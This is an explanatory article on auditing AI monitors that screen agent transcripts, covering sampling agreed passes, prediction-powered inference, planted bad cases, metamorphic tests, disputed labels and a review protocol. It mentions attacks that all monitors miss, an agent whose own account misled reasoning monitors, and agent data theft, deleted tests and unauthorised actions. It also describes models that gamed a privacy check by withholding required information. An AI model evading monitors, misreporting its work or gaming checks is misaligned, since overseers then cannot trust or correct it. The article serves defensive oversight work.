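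A labelled sample is much more likely to reveal shared errors when they are common. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so labelling 32 of their unanimous verdicts would expose at least one such error with 95% probability. Labels can also show what the errors have in common. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions.

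If the monitors share the blind spot described earlier, and none of them can recognise the attack in 50 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, 54 bad transcripts get past all three. A sample of 300 agreed passes would then have an 84% chance of containing no bad transcripts, and a sample of 3,000 would have an 18% chance.

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise a bad transcript when they read one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless we know how thorough the search was. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers noticed the same share of bad transcripts, 300 clean readings would put the upper limit on the rate of bad transcripts at about 7%.

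*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using an upper limit as an estimate can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with what is already known. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, 300 clean readings give an average error rate of 0.33%, or about 310 missed transcripts. A prior centred on 0.1%, with the weight of 1,000 earlier readings, gives about 70. But that prior has more weight than the 300 readings, so it needs a better basis than the monitors' own agreement.

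Lawyers already use this kind of audit in large US lawsuits. They select relevant documents with keywords or software, then run an "elusion test", which checks a sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. The law firm Hunton describes a ruling in which the court found such a test reasonable and proportionate. In an example from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, the sample implied that 100,000 discarded documents included between 60 and 810 relevant ones, so the search had found between 83% and 99% of the relevant documents.

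Sampling only the discarded documents can make a search look better than it was. ACEDS recommends also sampling documents that people have reviewed, including those they judged irrelevant. Operators could also recheck some of the flags that reviewers dismissed. They should agree beforehand on what they will do if a sample reveals a missed problem. In a case published by FindLaw, a sample of discarded documents turned up two relevant ones, and the parties then disputed whether more searches were required.

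Items on which two monitors agree need no labels if the question is only whether the new monitor is more accurate than the old one. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the item cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this to compare versions of a model. A judge model can direct the labelling towards suspicious disagreements, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being labelled. A bad judge then wastes labels but does not invalidate the result. However, two equally accurate versions can miss the same errors, and labelling only their disagreements would not reveal those errors.

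### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct a large number of model predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe it for scientists who have plenty of machine predictions but few careful measurements. For the share of bad transcripts, the estimate is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(unlabelled items) − (1/n) × Σ (f − Y)(labelled items)

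f is the monitor's verdict (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass), Y is the human label (1 for bad, 0 for good), N is the number of unlabelled items and n is the number of labelled ones. The first term is the monitor's flag rate. The formula subtracts the second term, which is the monitor's average error on the labelled sample.

Suppose one monitor flags 2.78% of the 100,000 transcripts, and people label another 1,000 drawn at random from the same traffic. They find ten bad ones. The monitor flags 28 of the 1,000, including eight of the bad ones. It therefore flags 18 more transcripts than are actually bad, or 1.8% of the sample, and the corrected estimate of the share of bad transcripts is 2.78% − 1.8% = 0.98%.

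The correction works even if the monitor is badly biased, because the labels measure the bias. The labelled items must be a random sample of the same traffic, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the labelled items and the traffic differ.

The correction can also make the estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for yes-or-no verdicts. The part that comes from the labelled sample is

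(monitor's error rate − bias²) / number of labels

With labels alone, the variance is θ(1 − θ) divided by the number of labels, where θ is the base rate. The monitor in the example is wrong on 2.18% of transcripts and only 1% are actually bad, so using its verdicts adds more noise to the estimate than it removes.

Multiplying the monitor's verdicts by a factor λ solves this problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents this version, which remains unbiased for any fixed λ and, with a good choice, is never less precise than labels alone. For the single monitor, the best λ is about 0.28. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which applies the method to AI outputs and multi-step agent runs, measures the gain by the effective sample size, the number of labels that would give the same precision without any model. At the error rates in the worked example,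 1,000 labels give:

| | 95% margin of error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±0.62 points | 1,000 |
| One monitor, λ = 1 | ±0.91 points | 460 |
| One monitor, best λ | ±0.54 points | 1,280 |
| Majority of three independent monitors, best λ | ±0.29 points | 4,600 |

These margins are rough because the sample contains only about ten bad transcripts. They also hold only if the operator fixes the sample size in advance. An operator who keeps labelling until the result looks good needs an interval that remains valid as labels come in, such as the one in *Pay Only for Disagreement*.

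### How many labels can a monitor save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on these savings. Let ρ be the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores. However many judge verdicts are available, n labels can then be worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

No unbiased method can do better if the labelled items are a simple random sample and both scores are yes-or-no. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels needed.

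For a monitored agent, the limit applies when the monitor makes mistakes at least as often as the agent misbehaves. Even a good monitor can meet that condition when misbehaviour is rare. The single monitor is wrong on 2.2% of transcripts and the agent misbehaves on 1%, so the limit applies, and the actual gain is a factor of 1.3. A monitor that caught all 1,000 bad transcripts and wrongly flagged 1,000 good ones would come close to the limit, with a factor of 1.98.

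The limit on label savings is higher for the majority vote of three independent monitors because that vote is wrong on only 0.22% of transcripts. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, with ε below 1, the limit becomes 2/ε, which is about 9 here. Real monitors share errors, so their majority vote would be less accurate and save fewer labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings for a test of general knowledge and a comparison of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the savings factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Earlier studies rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%. Larger savings remain possible where checking the work is much easier than doing it.

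A monitor's accuracy is a poor predictor of how many labels it saves. If 1% of transcripts are bad, a monitor that flagged a random 1% would match the true verdict 98% of the time and give the right base rate, but it would save no labels.

Scoring models by a judge's uncorrected verdicts can reverse their ranking. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, and also some that it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers contradicts the judge and counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score.

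### Planting cases with known answers

A random sample of 300 transcripts contains about three bad ones, which is too few to measure how many the monitors miss. An operator can instead plant 300 bad transcripts among the real ones. If every planted transcript is flagged by at least one monitor, the rule of three puts the panel's miss rate below about 1% for cases like these. Planted cases also show how often all the monitors miss the same transcript, which pairwise correlations cannot establish.

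The result depends on which cases the operator plants. If 5% of the planted cases contained the attack that no monitor can recognise, all three monitors would miss about 16 of the 300. If the people who wrote the cases had not thought of that attack, all three would miss about one. The operator would then conclude that 0.4% of bad transcripts get past the panel, when the true figure is 5.4%.

Anthropic's two-stage monitor, for example, missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks but 17% of real unauthorised actions. The two sets contained different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap is not purely an effect of using synthetic cases, but the 5.7% figure would still have been a poor estimate of the miss rate on the real actions. Replaying real incidents avoids this problem, though few companies have many incidents to replay. It also helps if the people who write the synthetic cases have not seen the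 monitors' instructions.

### Testing relations between verdicts

Some errors can be proved even when nobody knows the right answer. The sine of an angle x equals the sine of 180° − x, so if a program gives different results for the two, at least one is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then check whether the program's output changes accordingly.

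A monitor's verdict should stay the same if someone renames the files in a transcript or reorders steps that do not depend on each other. The monitor should flag the transcript if someone inserts a command that sends passwords to an outside server, whether or not the original was already bad. Asking a monitor about a claim and its opposite is a similar test.

An operator needs to test monitors on both harmless and harmful changes, because a monitor that passes everything gets a perfect score on the harmless changes but misses every harmful one.

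These tests are cheap. Running three monitors on 1,000 altered transcripts would cost between $120 and $1,260, at the 4 to 42 cents per grade that Apollo Research reported. Someone would also have to check that each alteration had the intended effect on the correct verdict. Removing a sentence in which the user authorised an action, for example, changes that verdict. The tests miss any error that the monitors make both before and after the alteration. If no monitor recognises an attack, all the monitors will pass it whether or not the files are renamed.

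### Looking for a different kind of evidence

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same thing, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Several language models reading one transcript are similar methods, so their agreement is evidence of reliability. Evidence of validity requires agreement with a different method, such as checking a record of network connections or running the agent's code.

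A fourth monitor of the same kind would catch about three of the 54 bad transcripts that get past three monitors with the blind spot. A crude check of system logs that catches only half of all bad transcripts would catch 27 of the 54, provided its misses are unrelated to the monitors'.

Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. An operator could use both a monitor and the logs to check for data theft and for deleted tests. The monitor's verdicts on theft should match the logs' evidence of theft more closely than they match the monitor's verdicts on deleted tests. If they do not, the monitor may be reacting to something else, such as how messy the transcript looks.

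A different kind of evidence can still come from an unreliable source. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent's account would have misled monitors that read its reasoning, and a log written by the agent could do the same. Reading a model's activations may also add little independence, since Gorbett and colleagues' probes barely reduced the part of the overlap that came from correlated errors.

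A different method may also answer a different question. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) criticise automated privacy checks that search an agent's messages for listed items in *PrivacyAlign*. A string search cannot determine whether a disclosure is acceptable, because that depends on who receives it and why. When they trained small models to satisfy such a check, the models leaked less, largely by also withholding information the task required.

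### Measuring agreement where there is nothing to find

Researchers judge the stability of a clustering by comparing it with the stability they get on data without clusters. Operators can get a similar baseline by running their monitors on transcripts known to be harmless. In the worked example, two independent monitors would agree slightly more often on harmless transcripts (96.08%) than on the real ones (95.80%). But only about 40 in 100,000 harmless transcripts would be flagged by both monitors, compared with 680 in 100,000 real ones.

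Agreement between human annotators also has to be compared with chance. For *PrivacyAlign*, people marked whether an agent's message leaked private information and whether it omitted something the task required. Pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on leaks and 75.8% on omissions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions. The annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72.4% of the time.

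The omission labels still had some value despite the low kappa. On 30 test items that the researchers carefully labelled themselves, the annotators' majority had a kappa of 0.39 with the researchers' labels. A baseline shows how much agreement to expect anyway, but accuracy still has to be measured against labels.

Finding harmless transcripts for the baseline also takes some labelling. They should resemble the real ones in length and type of work, since monitors may behave differently on short, simple tasks.

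### When the labels are disputed

All of these methods become harder to interpret when people disagree about the right verdict. Studies often combine several ratings into one, usually the median or the average, and treat the result as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice using human ratings of code summaries, code readability, and commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change. On every criterion, more than a third of the items lacked strong agreement. When six raters scored how well commit messages described the change, all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages.

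Pooling ratings can make a model look better than people, because pooling averages out individual quirks and so makes the pooled rating easier to agree with than another person's rating. On the commit messages whose explanations divided raters most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40 (both as Krippendorff's alpha). When He and colleagues instead compared each rater with the pooled ratings of the others, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could be due to chance.

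Selecting disputed items has a similar effect. Disputed items are those on which raters gave different scores, so the raters' agreement on them is bound to be low. A judge whose scores played no part in the selection does not have this handicap. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human raters by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, that person led the other raters by a similar amount, 0.48 for Java summaries and 0.39 for Python.

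Across all items, the best judge from each original study agreed less with the pooled ratings than individual people did, though the gap for code readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. An operator should therefore keep each reviewer's label, compare monitors with a reviewer whose label is not part of the pooled verdict, and use different reviewers to decide which transcripts are disputed.

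In an audit of agreed passes, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the real misses. If reviewers wrongly marked one good transcript in 200 as bad, they would report about 15 false misses in a sample of 3,000, compared with fewer than two real ones if the monitors have the blind spot. A second person should therefore read every apparent miss without knowing the first person's verdict.

Labels are also not external if models helped produce them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated to those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

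The same is true of labels that the monitors have seen. Tamber and colleagues gave judge models the human annotations of two example responses to the same task. Average kappa between judges on leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71. In a separate test, showing judges the annotations for the other response in a pair raised their agreement with the researchers' labels from 0.45 to 0.54. The annotations made the judges more accurate as well as more likely to agree with each other, but an operator who shows labels to the judges needs fresh ones for the audit.

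### A protocol for 100,000 transcripts

Suppose the company in the worked example has three monitors with the blind spot but does not know about it. At least two monitors flag about 1,000 transcripts, exactly one flags about 5,760, and none flags the other 93,230. Before looking at any results, the company writes down what counts as misbehaviour, how many transcripts people will read and what it will do if they find a miss. It could then take these steps:

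| Step | Reading time | Claim it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Run the monitors on harmless transcripts | Little, if these already exist | Agreed flags are more common in real work than false alarms would explain |
| Run them on 1,000 altered transcripts | A few hours of spot checks | No monitor passes everything, and harmless edits seldom change a verdict |
| Plant 300 bad transcripts | None, but people must write them | If none gets past the whole panel, it misses fewer than 1% of cases like these |
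| Read every transcript with two or three flags | 167 hours | Each of these transcripts is bad or good, as far as reviewers can tell |
| Read 600 random transcripts with one flag | 100 hours | An estimate of how many bad transcripts this group contains |
| Read 3,000 random agreed passes | 500 hours | If all are good, at most about 0.1% of agreed passes contain misbehaviour that reviewers can recognise |
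| Search the logs of all agreed passes | Depends on the number of hits | Particular acts, such as connecting to an unapproved server, do not appear in the logs |

The reading takes 767 hours, compared with almost 16,700 for all 100,000 transcripts. Reviewers would confirm about 886 bad transcripts among those with two or three flags. If they found six bad transcripts among the 600 they read with one flag, there would probably be between 21 and 125 among all those with one flag. If they also found none among the 3,000 agreed passes they read, adding the lower ends of the ranges together, and then the upper ends, would give a total of between about 910 and 1,100 bad transcripts. Labelling 1,000 transcripts at random would give a range of roughly 400 to 1,600.

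The sample of agreed passes would most likely contain one or two of the 54 bad transcripts that every monitor missed. If reviewers found one, they could only estimate the total as somewhere between one and about 170. But they would have an example of an attack that the monitors cannot recognise, and they could search the logs and the other agreed passes for similar ones.

If the monitors keep a shared memory of earlier verdicts, the company should correct every copy of a wrong verdict at once. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) models 16 records, 14 of them wrong, that keep updating to match the majority of a few others. Correcting nine randomly chosen records is enough on average to shift the group towards the right answer, but a 95% chance of lasting recovery takes 23 corrections. This is because random corrections sometimes go to the same record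 twice, and the wrong majority can overwrite them.

The limits from random samples apply only to these 100,000 transcripts. If the company changes the agent, the monitors or the kind of work, it has to draw new samples and plant cases with new attacks.
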